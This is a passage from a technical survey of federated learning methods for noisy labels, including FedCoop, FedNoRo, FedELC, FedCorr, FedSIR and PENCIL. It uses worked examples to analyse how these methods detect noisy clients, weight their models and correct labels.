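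Replacing labels accounts for much of FedCoop's accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and evenly mixed clients, accuracy was 92.03% for the full method and 72.93% when the large network trained only on accepted examples. Removing the helpers lowered accuracy by about two points at this noise rate and by about twenty at 70% noise. Kim and colleagues discard examples instead because replacement labels can be wrong. They attribute another method's weak results in their tests to the many false corrections it made under heavy noise. The two papers used different networks and very different class mixes, so their results don't show which policy is better.

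A FedCoop client uploads its small network, its class averages and its estimated share of wrong labels, and downloads the helpers' networks, in addition to the usual model exchange. Tam and colleagues consider the extra traffic negligible with one or two helpers. They also argue that the global class averages reveal nothing about individual images, because each average combines many. But clients first upload their own averages to the server, and if a hospital has only one accepted image of a rare disease, its average for that class is the features of that image.

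### The global model as a second opinion

A client can check its labels against a second model without needing another client's, because it receives the global model every round. *Learning Locally, Revising Globally* (2024) reports that the global model is slower to overfit wrong labels. A plausible reason is that averaging dilutes what each client has memorised.

*FedFixer* (Ji, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adapts Co-teaching to federated learning. Each client pairs the global model with a personalised one adapted to its own data, and each model trains on low-loss examples selected by the other. The personalised model is meant to handle images peculiar to the client, such as dogs photographed in a dark yard, which can have high losses under the global model even if their labels are right. But it can overfit the client's wrong labels, so the global model is needed to limit this overfitting.

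*FedClean* (Jiang and Zhang, 2025) uses the two views to correct suspect labels instead of dropping or down-weighting them. Each client first uses a noisy-label method designed for central datasets to pick out the examples it considers clean, and the clients train a global model on those alone. Jiang and Zhang then describe correcting labels in two stages, first from what the client has learned locally and then from the global model's predictions. Wen and colleagues describe the method's test as a loss-based comparison of the given and inferred labels. Finally, the server combines the models with an aggregation rule meant to reduce the effect of any remaining noise.

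The main advantage is that no client needs to have clean labels. Some correction methods first look for clean clients and build on them, which, as Dong and colleagues point out, fails when every client's labels come from the same careless annotators. Comparing a client's own model with the global one is also more private than using neighbours' models, as FedRN does, because the client already has both and doesn't need a copy of anyone else's.

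The global model can still be bad at detecting wrong labels, as Tam and colleagues found when they used it alone on ten clients with 50% symmetric noise. A model may have memorised few wrong labels only because it has learned little overall. FedClean also depends on the loss, which is less reliable when clients' class mixes differ. Wen and colleagues compared FedClean with their own method on CIFAR-10, using clients with strongly skewed class mixes. FedClean beat FedAvg when each client had its own noise pattern but did slightly worse than FedAvg when all clients shared one.

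### When agreement means a label is correct

All these methods assume that a label is more likely to be right if several models support it. A constructed example shows what that takes. Five models classify a photo as a cat or a dog. Each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong if three, four or five models are wrong:

$$\underbrace{10 \times 0.2^3 \times 0.8^2}_{\text{three wrong}} + \underbrace{5 \times 0.2^4 \times 0.8}_{\text{four wrong}} + \underbrace{0.2^5}_{\text{five wrong}} = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 = 0.0579 .$$

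The factors 10 and 5 count the ways to choose which models are wrong. Voting reduces the error rate from 20% to about 5.8%.

Now suppose two of the five collude and always vote for the wrong class. One mistake among the three honest models is enough to give them a majority, so the vote is wrong with probability

$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488 .$$

At 48.8%, the vote is little better than a coin toss and much worse than any single honest model.

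Collusion affects unanimous votes even more. Without it, all five models are right with probability $0.8^5 = 0.328$ and all wrong with probability $0.2^5 = 0.00032$, so about one unanimous vote in 1,025 is wrong. With two colluders, the five models can never agree on the right answer, so every unanimous vote is wrong.

These percentages do not apply directly to FedRN and FedCoop, which combine probabilities or losses instead of counting votes and use two or three models rather than five. But both methods depend on the same assumption, and with so few models, a single model from a dishonest client has a large influence on the result.

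### Why federated models share mistakes

Honest clients' models are not independent either, because they all start each round from the same global model, in FedRN as in FedAvg. If the global model mistakes some fluffy cats for dogs, every local model starts with that error. A few passes over a client's own data may correct it, but only if the client has correctly labelled images of similar cats. A client with only horses and frogs has no such images, so its model's agreement with the label "dog" mostly repeats the global model's prediction.

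A client's wrong labels can also influence the neighbours' models that it later borrows to check them. The labels affect the client's local model, which is included in the average from which its neighbours start their next round.

Han and colleagues gave their two networks different starting weights so that they would learn differently. FedAvg cannot easily use different starting weights, because averaging networks trained from different random starts does not usually produce one that works.

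Another constructed example gives an idea of the cost. Each of the five models is still wrong 20% of the time, but on 10% of photos they all make the same mistake because they inherited it. On the remaining 90%, each is wrong independently with probability $1/9$, which keeps the individual error rate at $0.1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac19 = 0.2$. For those photos, the sum used earlier gives a majority error of 0.0115. Overall, the majority is wrong with probability

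$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.0115 = 0.110 ,$$

almost twice the figure for independent models. A unanimous vote is now wrong about one time in six, rather than one in 1,025. Adding more models of the same kind cannot bring the error below 10%, because they would all share the inherited mistakes.

The way FedRN and FedCoop choose models probably strengthens the dependence. Both favour models similar to the client's own, FedRN by their outputs and FedCoop by their weights. FedRN then trains the final layer of each borrowed model on examples that the client's model has already accepted, so any wrong labels among them influence the model meant to provide an independent check. Kim and colleagues recognise that these examples can include many wrong labels, which is why they leave the rest of the borrowed model unchanged.

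There is a good reason to prefer similar models, though. When Kim and colleagues left out the adaptation step in their most skewed setting, with noise rates of up to 40%, choosing neighbours by similarity alone gave 65.03% accuracy, compared with 56.06% for expertise alone. A model that has never learned a client's classes makes independent mistakes about them, but too many to be useful. However, choosing by similarity will tend to give a clinic with few images of a rare condition neighbours that also have few, and their models may reject the same correct labels.

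Both papers also varied the number of borrowed models, and adding more hardly helped. In FedCoop, accuracy at 40% symmetric noise was 91.08% with one helper and 91.04% with five. In FedRN's hardest CIFAR-10 setting, accuracy was 60.33% with one neighbour, 62.94% with two and 63.10% with five. Shared mistakes among the models could explain this pattern, and so could the order of selection, since the server picks the best candidates first and each additional one is a little worse.

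## Sorting clients into clean and noisy groups and weighting their models

Checking labels that are already good wastes effort and can corrupt correct ones, so many systems first decide which *clients* need correction. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *FedNoRo*, developed a widely copied procedure for doing this in federations of hospitals. Jiang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Noisy Clients in Federated Learning with End-to-end Label Correction*, adopted it for their method FedELC, which then learns new labels for the clients in the noisy group. They limit this step to the noisy group partly because it makes local training about 30% slower.

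### The client-by-class loss matrix

1. The clients train a global model with FedAvg for a few warm-up rounds (10 or 20 in the experiments), ideally stopping before it memorises many wrong labels.
2. Each client runs this model on its own data and averages the loss separately for each given label. It sends the server the resulting list, one number per class.
3. The server stacks the lists into a matrix with a row for each client and a column for each class. If a client has no examples with some label, the server fills the gap with the lowest value in that column. It then rescales every column to run from 0 to 1.
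4. The server fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the rows. The group whose centre is closer to zero is "clean" and the other is "noisy".

FedRN fits such a mixture to the losses of individual examples. Here each point represents a client and has one coordinate per class, and the fit groups the points into two clusters.

During local training, Wu and colleagues also use logit adjustment, which adds the logarithm of each class's share of the client's data to the network's logit for that class. For a clinic with 95% common and 5% rare cases, this adds $\ln 0.95 = -0.05$ to the common class's logit and $\ln 0.05 = -3.00$ to the rare one's. To offset this and fit the labels, the network has to learn to give rare cases a higher rare-class logit. The clinic drops the adjustment when it uses the model to predict, so the model is less biased towards the common condition.

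Filling a gap with the lowest loss makes sense for an honest client, since a hospital with no scans labelled "tumour" has no wrong "tumour" labels. But the server can tell from the gap that the hospital has no scans with that label.

### Why one average per client is not enough

Suppose the warm-up model has an average loss of 0.1 on correctly labelled healthy scans and 1.0 on correctly labelled malignant ones, because malignant scans are rare across the federation. Three hospitals report as follows.

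| Hospital | Labelled healthy / malignant | Loss, healthy | Loss, malignant | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, correct labels | 90 / 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| Cancer centre, correct labels | 20 / 80 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| General, some wrong labels | 90 / 10 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.52 |

Any cut-off on the overall loss that flags the hospital with wrong labels also flags the cancer centre. The cancer centre has the same loss as the careful general hospital within each class, while the hospital with wrong labels stands out in both classes.

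The model's bias towards common classes also makes some labelling errors harder to detect. Wu and colleagues note that a benign tumour mislabelled "healthy" gives a much smaller loss than one mislabelled "malignant". Rescaling the columns helps because a small rise in a low-loss class then counts as much as a large rise in a high-loss class.

Wu and colleagues tested detection on brain scans with five types of haemorrhage, divided among 20 clients. The noise was accidental. As in FedLID, the wrong labels were mistakes a network was likely to make, but each noisy client had its own network. They relabelled 30–50% of each noisy client's images, favouring those that were hard for its network to classify. In the table, recall is the share of noisy clients that the mixture flagged, and precision is the share of flagged clients that were noisy. "All correct" is their matching ratio, which, judging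 by the figures, is the share of fits that sorted all 20 clients correctly. All three rows use logit adjustment.

| Each client reports | Recall, 6 noisy | Precision, 6 noisy | All correct, 6 noisy | Recall, 8 noisy | Precision, 8 noisy | All correct, 8 noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall loss | 100.00 | 47.14 | 0.00 | 89.41 | 80.46 | 0.00 |
| Loss per class | 99.48 | 97.78 | 96.93 | 81.10 | 100.00 | 47.09 |
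| Loss per class, rescaled | 99.70 | 98.76 | 98.28 | 90.23 | 100.00 | 88.82 |

When six clients were noisy, flagging clients by their overall loss identified all six, but more than half of the flagged clients were clean. Using per-class losses instead removed nearly all these false alarms.

The percentages are averages over 10,000 random starts of the mixture fit, all using the same reported losses. They therefore measure how much the result depends on the starting point. Dividing the data differently or drawing the noise again could give quite different figures.

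The method also assumes that a class looks much the same at every client. Wu and colleagues argue that this holds for medical scans because hospitals follow standard imaging protocols. It does not hold for the client who photographs dogs in a dark yard, whose losses are high even with correct labels. Rescaling is also sensitive to the most extreme client. If one client reports a loss of 10 for a class and all the others report between 0.2 and 1.2, the others' rescaled losses fall between 0 and about 0.1, which leaves almost no difference between them in that column.

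### Two groups, even if all clients are alike

The number of groups is set before the mixture model is fitted, so the fit divides clients into two groups even if they all have the same share of wrong labels. Their losses still differ slightly because of chance and differences in their mix of classes.

Jiang and colleagues used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labelled by paid online workers, who got about 40% of the labels wrong. The mixture split the clients into a "clean" group and a slightly smaller "noisy" group, but both had about 40% wrong labels. FedELC then corrects the "noisy" group's labels and trusts the similarly inaccurate labels of the "clean" group.

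Their artificial noise has no natural boundary between clean and noisy clients either. The noise rate rises in equal steps from zero at the first client to a maximum at the last. If the maximum is 40%, even a perfect split leaves the clean half with about 10% wrong labels on average, and its noisiest clients with almost 20%. Jiang and colleagues therefore call the groups "relatively" clean and noisy, and the noisy group did have the higher average noise rate. The clients in the brain-scan test were easier to sort, because each had either no wrong labels or at least 30%.

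Before dividing the clients, a server could check whether one group fits their losses about as well as two. Standard criteria for this penalise a fit for each additional parameter. FedNoRo and FedELC instead fix the number of groups at two.

### FedENLC: three groups, and correction for the noisiest

*FedENLC* (2026) builds the same matrix but sorts clients into clean, ambiguous and noisy groups. It uses a Bayesian mixture, whose prior assumptions about each group's size, centre and spread prevent extreme estimates when there are few clients. Such estimates are a danger when there are many classes. With CIFAR-100, each client is a point in 100 dimensions, so fully describing the spread of one group takes 5,050 numbers, but the experiments have only 100 clients.

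FedENLC also changes the warm-up. It first smooths each given label, moving 5% of the probability evenly over all the classes. To the usual cross-entropy it then adds a reverse cross-entropy, in which the label and the prediction swap places:

$$\ell_{\text{rev}}(y,p) = -\sum_c p_c \log y_c .$$

With ten classes, each wrong class has a probability of 0.005 in the smoothed label, so the reverse term cannot exceed $-\ln 0.005 = 5.3$. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such limit. Combining the two therefore reduces the relative influence of extreme disagreements, many of which come from wrong labels.

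Correction is then restricted to the clients most likely to be noisy. The share selected is

$$0.1 + 0.001\,C + 0.05\,(1-\alpha) + P,$$

limited to between 10% and 30%, where $C$ is the number of classes, $\alpha$ is the Dirichlet parameter and $P$ is the mixture's confidence in its detection. The formula is less adaptive than it looks. With ten classes and $\alpha = 1$, it reaches the 30% limit as soon as $P$ is 0.19. A client's most probable group out of three always has a probability of at least a third, so if $P$ is that probability, the share is 30% in every setting tested. A real server would not know $\alpha$ either, because it describes how an experimenter divided the data.

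*FedENLC* tests these choices by measuring the final model's precision and recall, again with accidental noise. Going back to two groups and an ordinary mixture model made little difference when clients were mildly skewed, but lowered both measures when the skew was stronger. Using plain cross-entropy in the warm-up hurt performance most, so better loss values mattered more than a third group.

### FedCorr: how scattered a client's predictions are

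FedCorr, the method of Xu and colleagues, sorts clients by the local intrinsic dimensionality of their predictions rather than by loss. This dimensionality measures how many directions a point's neighbours spread in. If doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, the points lie roughly on a surface, and the dimension is $\log 4/\log 2 = 2$. Eight times as many would give a dimension of 3.

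The points here are lists of class probabilities. A network that has trained on correct labels gives most images a probability near 1 for one class, so its predictions form tight clusters. Wrong labels pull some predictions away from their cluster, each towards a different class, and the clusters spread in more directions. To estimate the dimension at one prediction, the client takes the distances $r_1, \dots, r_m$ to its $m$ nearest neighbours, the largest being $r_{\max}$:

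$$\widehat{\text{LID}} = -\left( \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln \frac{r_i}{r_{\max}} \right)^{-1}.$$

Each client averages this score over its examples and sends the average to the server. The server adds up each client's averages over successive passes through the federation and fits a two-component mixture model to the totals. Xu and colleagues use totals because the scores of clean and noisy clients overlap more as training goes on, partly because FedCorr also corrects labels during training.

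Each client in the noisy group then fits a second mixture to the losses of its own examples and estimates its noise rate as the share that fall in the high-loss group. The client replaces the labels of the highest-loss examples in the high-loss group with the global model's predicted class, provided the model is confident enough. Next, only clients with an estimated noise rate of at most 10% continue training the model, and the remaining clients use it to correct more labels. FedCorr ends with ordinary FedAvg on all clients.

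The first stage is slow because only one client trains in each round, so five passes over 100 clients take 500 consecutive rounds. Xu and colleagues removed this schedule in their hardest CIFAR-10 setting, where 80% of clients are noisy, each with at least half its labels randomised. Accuracy fell from 90.59% to 72.71%.

Xu and colleagues show that the summed dimensionality scores separate clean from noisy clients well when all clients have the same class mix. When Wu and colleagues applied the dimensionality score to their brain scans, it identified all six noisy clients but also flagged five clean ones. They were testing a competitor's measure on the kind of data their own method is designed for, but the result is plausible because a single score per client, like an overall loss, does not separate the effects of class balance and label quality. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a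 noisy client that joins late may pass as clean because it has had less time to build up a high total.

### FedSIR: overlap between classes

*FedSIR* (Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) uses the features inside the network instead of its outputs. Each client trains briefly, then collects the features of its images for each label and computes their dominant direction, the single direction that best represents them (the leading singular vector of the feature matrix). For every pair of classes, the client then measures how closely the two directions align, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical.

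Wrong labels bring these directions closer together. In a constructed example, every cat has the feature vector $(1, 0)$ and every dog has $(0.6, 0.8)$. With correct labels the alignment is 0.60. If 30% of the images under each label show the other animal, each dominant direction turns about 12.5 degrees towards the other, and the alignment rises to 0.88.

Each client sends the server two numbers: the average alignment over all pairs of classes and the average squared alignment. The server fits a two-group mixture to these pairs of numbers. Each client compares only its own classes with one another, so the clients' features don't have to be comparable at this stage.

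Errors confined to a few classes can be hard to see in the averages. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so if a client confuses only cats and dogs and the other alignments hardly change, the rise in that pair's alignment from 0.60 to 0.88 adds just 0.006 to the client's average. Gholami and colleagues tested only symmetric noise, which affects every pair, and leave asymmetric noise to future work. They also had just ten clients, whereas an unrestricted mixture of two groups in two dimensions has eleven adjustable parameters. They report no detection accuracy.

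The noisy clients then correct their labels using references from the clean group. For each class, the server combines the clean clients' dominant directions, along with 12 further directions in which the class varies little by comparison. A noisy client classifies each image once by the dominant direction it matches best and once by the further directions in which it has the least remaining variation. It changes the label only if both methods give the same class. With three clean clients and 90% noise, this correction raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.00% to 84.51%. If the mixture puts a noisy client in the clean group, that client's distorted directions become part of the references.

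### Weighting models by distance

Once the server has two groups, it can give the noisy clients' models less weight in the average. For each client $i$, Wu and colleagues measure the distance from its model to the nearest model of a *clean* client, then divide by the largest such distance:

$$d_i = \min_{j \in S_{\text{clean}}} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert_2, \qquad D_i = \frac{d_i}{\max_j d_j}.$$

A clean client's nearest clean model is its own, so its distance is zero. The new global model is

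$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{n_i e^{-D_i}}{\sum_j n_j e^{-D_j}} .$$

Since $D_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the factor $e^{-D_i}$ lies between $e^{-1} = 0.37$ and 1. The numerator is therefore at least $0.37\,n_i$. The denominator is at most $n$, the total number of examples, because no factor exceeds 1. It follows that

$$\alpha_i \;\ge\; 0.37\,\frac{n_i}{n},$$

so a client judged noisy always keeps at least about 37% of its normal FedAvg weight.

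If ten clients have equal amounts of data and three are noisy, with $D$ equal to 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the noisy clients' factors are 0.37, 0.61 and 0.82. Their shares of the average fall from 10% each to 4.2%, 6.9% and 9.3%, and each clean client's share rises to 11.4%. If six of the ten clients are noisy, together they keep at least 36% of the total weight, even with all six at the maximum distance.

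Dividing by the largest distance makes the penalty relative. If only one noisy client takes part in a round, its $D$ is 1 and its factor is 0.37, even if its model is almost identical to a clean one. If one model has extremely large parameters, $D$ is close to 0 for the other noisy clients, and they keep almost their full averaging weight. The extreme model keeps at least 37% of its own averaging weight, which is enough to ruin the average. Distance-aware weighting therefore does not provide the protection against Byzantine clients that robust aggregation is meant to provide.

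Jiang and colleagues print the distance formula with the minimum taken over all clients selected in the round, not just the clean ones, yet they state that the distance is zero for clean clients. If the minimum includes client $i$ itself, its nearest model is its own, so every distance is zero and $D_i$ becomes zero divided by zero. If it excludes client $i$, clean clients also have positive distances, and a hospital with careful labels but unusual patients is given less weight. *FedENLC* repeats both the formula and the claim. Both methods take the weighting from earlier work that includes FedNoRo, whose formula does give clean clients a distance of zero, so the minimum should run over the clean clients only. When just ten of 100 clients take part in each round, as in FedELC, an implementation also needs a rule for rounds with no clean client. If 80 of the 100 are noisy, about one round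 in ten will have none.

Gholami and colleagues use the clean clients, but they print the factor as $e^{-d_i}$, without dividing $d_i$ by the largest distance. The factor can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero. A distance of 5 would reduce it to 0.007, effectively excluding the client.

The measured benefit of weighting varies widely. On brain scans with eight noisy clients out of 20, weighting alone raised the best balanced accuracy (the average over classes) from 66.60% to 69.32%, while leaving the noisy clients out gave 69.67%. On skin images with 12 noisy clients, weighting gave 65.72%, slightly better than the 64.94% from leaving them out. In FedELC, weighting added only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. In FedSIR, it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points at 30% noise and raised it by 0.8 points at 90%, probably because the down-weighted models were still good enough to count at full weight when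 noise was low.

In FedNoRo, weighting helped more when noisy clients also trained partly to match the global model's predictions instead of their given labels. The two steps together gave 70.69% on the brain scans. The second step without weighting gave 64.53%, which was worse than using neither. Wu and colleagues explain that, without weighting, noisy clients influence the global model too much and then train on predictions that contain their own errors.

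### What the server takes on trust

The server fits the mixture and computes the distances itself, but it sorts clients using figures they report. Each client calculates its own loss vector in FedNoRo, FedELC and FedENLC, its own dimensionality score in FedCorr, and its own alignment figures in FedSIR. The server cannot recompute any of these without the client's data.

A client sorted into the clean group avoids correction and keeps its full factor of 1, however strange its model is. The server also uses that client's model as a reference for measuring the other clients' distances. With eight noisy brain-scan clients, a recall of about 90% means that on average nearly one is placed in the clean group by mistake, and another noisy client with a similar model then keeps most of its weight as well. A Byzantine client can try to get into the clean group by sending an invented loss vector.

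It is harder to predict whether the server will detect a label-flipping client that reports its losses truthfully. Suppose the client has 100 real cats with an average loss of 0.2 and 100 horses relabelled as cats with an average loss of 3.0. Its average loss for "cat" is 1.6, which should stand out in that column. But it has no examples labelled "horse", so the server fills that gap with the lowest loss for that class in the federation, as if the client were the cleanest possible. Its losses for all other classes look normal. Whether the mixture flags the client depends on how much one high value counts against nine low ones. The detection figures above don't cover this case, because they all come from accidental noise. Jiang and colleagues mention malicious clients as one reason to detect noisy ones, but they too tested only random errors and errors that occur naturally in human labelling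 and web data.

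## Learning the labels together with the model

In FedELC, the clients in the noisy group correct their labels by joint label optimisation. Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018) developed the idea for central training on a single dataset in *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*. In their version, it is easy to see what can go wrong when a network helps to choose its own labels.

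### Alternating between weights and labels

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest loss on a fixed set of labels. Tanaka and colleagues minimise the loss over the labels too. Each pass over the data has two steps:

1. Hold the labels fixed and adjust the weights by gradient descent.
2. Hold the weights fixed and replace every label with the network's current prediction for that image.

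The new label can be the single most probable class or a soft label. On CIFAR-10 with 70% of the labels re-drawn at random, soft labels gave slightly higher test accuracy (86.0% against 85.7%). Soft labels also show how uncertain each label is. With 40% asymmetric noise, 99.8% of the learned labels with a top probability above 0.99 were correct, compared with 73.1% of those below 0.9.

Replacing labels with predictions helps only if the predictions are better than the labels. Tanaka and colleagues therefore rely on networks fitting correct labels first, and they prolong this phase with a high learning rate (large steps in the weights). At a rate of 0.2, test accuracy stayed high throughout training, while at 0.02 it declined as the network memorised the noise. They also keep the original labels for the first 70 passes through the data, then replace them with the average of the last ten passes'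 predictions rather than the latest one. At 70% noise, validation accuracy was 38.0% when they changed labels from the start, compared with 85.5% when they waited. After 200 passes, they discard the network and train a new one on the final labels.

### Two ways to reach a low loss without learning

The classification loss in this method is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between label and prediction,

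$$\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,p) = \sum_c y_c \log \frac{y_c}{p_c},$$

which is the cross-entropy minus the label's own entropy. It is zero when the two match. On its own, this loss has two useless solutions, and Tanaka and colleagues add a term against each.

The first is collapse. If the network predicts "cat" with certainty for every image and every label becomes "cat", the loss is zero. The **class-prior term** prevents this by comparing the network's average prediction $\bar p$ with the share $\pi_c$ that each class should have:

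$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \sum_c \pi_c \log \frac{\pi_c}{\bar p_c}.$$

With three equally common classes and an average prediction of $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$, the term is 1.98. It grows without limit as the average probability of any expected class approaches zero.

The second is that the weights and labels stop changing once each soft label equals the network's prediction, because the classification loss is then zero for every image and has no gradient. The **entropy term** adds the average entropy of the predictions to the loss. Confident predictions have lower entropy, so the weights keep changing to make the predictions more confident, and the labels follow at the next update.

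### Why a uniform class prior does not suit a federated client

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so Tanaka and colleagues set every $\pi_c$ to one tenth. That is true of the whole dataset but seldom of one client's share of it. Take the clinic with 950 images of a common condition and 50 of a rare one. If its network classifies every image correctly, the average prediction is $(0.95, 0.05)$, and a uniform prior gives a penalty of

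$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.95} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.05} = 0.83 .$$

The network would have to assign 450 common cases to the rare class to bring the penalty to zero with confident predictions. If a client has no images of some class, the penalty on correct predictions is infinite.

The client could instead set the prior to the class shares among its given labels, as Tanaka and colleagues do for Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photos from shopping websites. This works if errors leave the class totals roughly unchanged, but it can fail when a client's labels are flipped. Say a client has 100 cats, 100 dogs and 100 horses, and labels all the horses "cat". The prior is then two thirds cats, one third dogs and no horses. The penalty is zero for a network that has learned the flipped labels and $\tfrac23 \ln 2 = 0.46$ for one that recognises every animal. To set the right prior, the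 client would need its true class shares, which it can't work out from the wrong labels.

An accurate prior can improve accuracy considerably. In *Probabilistic End-to-end Noise Correction for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Yi and Wu (2019) ran the method of Tanaka and colleagues on CIFAR-10 without the prior. At 40% asymmetric noise, final accuracy was 91.55%, close to the 91.7% that Tanaka and colleagues reported with the prior. At 50% noise, it was 68.35%, against 84.7% with the prior. Half of all trucks are then labelled "automobile", so the labels alone don't favour either class for a truck, and knowing that the two classes are equally large helps to decide between them. The two teams used different implementations, so the prior may not account for the whole gap.

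Even an accurate prior is hard to apply with many classes, because the method estimates $\bar p$ from one batch at a time. With 100 equally common classes, a typical batch of 128 is missing about 28 of them. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation cannot handle a large number of classes or extreme imbalance.

### PENCIL: adjusting labels by gradient descent

Yi and Wu's method, PENCIL, drops the class prior and instead ties each learned label to its own given label. Each image has adjustable scores, one per class, and the softmax of these scores is the image's soft label $y$. Gradient descent updates the scores and the network's weights at the same time instead of alternating between them.

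The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,y) \;+\; \alpha\Big(-\sum_c g_c \log y_c\Big) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{C}\,H(p).$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $g$ is the given label, with a 1 for the named class and 0 elsewhere. The middle part is the **compatibility term**, the cross-entropy between the given label and the soft label $y$. It is close to zero when $y$ matches the given label and rises as $y$ moves away from it.

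The KL divergence now has the prediction first and the label second, the reverse of the order that Tanaka and colleagues used. Yi and Wu got very poor results with the original order. In *PENCIL*, a later version of the paper, Yi, Wang and Wu (2022) again find the reversed order better suited to correcting noise. The gradients show why. Each soft label starts with almost all its probability on the given class. If a photo labelled "horse" has predicted probabilities of $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ for cat, dog and horse, the gradient for the label's cat score is $y_{\text{cat}} - p_{\text{cat}} = -0.70$ in the reversed order. In the original order it is about $-0.0005$, because every term contains the factor $y_{\text{cat}}$, which is nearly zero, so the label would hardly move however confident the network was.

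Yi and Wu train the network in three phases. They first train it on the given labels at a high learning rate. They then optimise the weights and labels together under the full loss. Finally, they freeze the labels and fine-tune the network on them with a decreasing learning rate.

On CIFAR-10 with 70% symmetric noise, this raised the number of correct labels from about 16,000 to about 39,000 out of 45,000. On a set of bird photos with few or no wrong labels, it did not noticeably reduce accuracy, so it may do little harm to clean clients that a server mistakenly sorts into the noisy group. But the bird model was trained centrally, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

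PENCIL failed on CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise. Yi and Wu explain that too few of the labels were correct to start the correction. This cannot fully explain the failure, because the method still reached about 61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 90% noise, using settings they had tuned to the noise rate. For asymmetric noise of 40% and above, they also set $\alpha$ to zero, so the given labels no longer constrained the learned ones. A federated client does not know its noise rate, so it cannot choose its settings this way.

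### FedELC's local update, line by line

Jiang and colleagues run a version of PENCIL's second phase on each noisy client, with the same settings for all. After the 20 warm-up rounds, a noisy client does the following in each round it joins.

1. It copies the global model it has received.
2. It sets each image's label scores to $K = 10$ for the given class and 0 for the others. The softmax of these scores is the soft label $y$. With ten classes, it gives the given class a probability of 0.9996.
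3. For a batch of 64 images, it computes the model's predictions $p$.
4. It computes the classification loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ between $p$ and $y$, the compatibility term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$ between $y$ and the given label, and the entropy term $\mathcal{L}_e$ of $p$.
5. It adds them up: $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_e$.
6. It takes one gradient step in the model's weights, at a learning rate of 0.01, and one in the label scores, at a rate of 1,000. With 100 classes, the rate for the labels is 5,000.
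7. It repeats steps 3 to 6 until it has gone through its data five times.
8. It averages the trained model's prediction for each image with the learned soft label, multiplies the result by 10, and stores it as the new label scores. The softmax of these scores is the estimated label.

The client then sends its weights to the server but keeps the labels, so the server cannot check whether the client has corrected any labels. But the client's owner can compare the estimated labels with the given ones and review those that differ.

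The compatibility term contains no predictions, so it changes only the labels, while the entropy term contains no labels and changes only the weights. The classification loss changes both, bringing the labels and the model's predictions closer together, and the outcome depends on which of the two changes more.

The algorithm as printed performs step 2 every time a client takes part, which would discard the labels from the previous round. Jiang and colleagues describe the correction as gradual, so their program may keep the labels between rounds. If it does, a client that takes part in one round in ten has about 50 passes to refine its labels over the remaining 100 rounds. If not, the client has five passes each time it takes part, and the merged labels from step 8 are an output for the owner that doesn't affect later training.

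The label learning rate also needs care. Programs usually average the loss over the batch, which divides the gradient for any one image by 64. A rate of 1,000 then moves the scores by 15.6 times the difference between label and prediction. If a photo labelled "dog" has predicted probabilities of 0.65 for cat and 0.35 for dog, the first step takes the cat score from 0 to 10.2 and the dog score from 10 to $-0.2$. The soft label switches from "dog" to "cat" in one step and back in the next. Dividing the classification loss by the number of classes, as Yi and Wu do, would make the steps from that loss ten times smaller on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues advise choosing the rate based on the size of the gradients, and found that accuracy varied little with the rate.

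### How much disagreement changes a label

If the steps are small enough for the soft label to converge, the two terms that contain $y$ determine its final value for a fixed prediction.

Jiang and colleagues write the classification loss only as $\mathrm{CE}(p, y)$, which leaves open whether the prediction or the label is the target. *FedENLC* describes it as reverse cross-entropy, which agrees with the order that Yi and Wu chose. Adding the compatibility term gives

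$$-\sum_c p_c \log y_c \;-\; \alpha \sum_c g_c \log y_c \;=\; -\sum_c (p_c + \alpha g_c)\log y_c .$$

This is a cross-entropy with the weights $p_c + \alpha g_c$, which add up to $1 + \alpha$. It is lowest when $y$ is proportional to those weights:

$$y^* = \frac{p + \alpha g}{1 + \alpha}.$$

The given class therefore gets a bonus of $\alpha$. Another class overtakes it only if

$$p_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{given}} > \alpha .$$

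FedELC uses $\alpha = 0.2$. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents MaskedOptim as an improvement on FedELC and sets $\alpha$ to 0.5. For the photo labelled "dog" with probabilities of 0.65 for cat and 0.35 for dog, the difference is 0.30, so FedELC changes the label and MaskedOptim keeps it.

| Soft label (cat, dog) | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ |
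|---|---|---|
| After settling | (0.54, 0.46) | (0.43, 0.57) |
| After merging with the prediction | (0.87, 0.13) | (0.70, 0.30) |

The second row shows what step 8 does if the prediction stays the same. Averaging the soft label with the prediction halves the influence of the given label, and the condition for a change falls to

$$p_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{given}} > \frac{\alpha}{2 + \alpha},$$

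which is 0.09 for FedELC and 0.20 for MaskedOptim. MaskedOptim would thus train this photo as a dog and then list it as a cat. Multiplying by 10 before the softmax also makes the estimate look more certain than its source. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the merged label has a cat probability of 0.87, although the model gave only 0.65.

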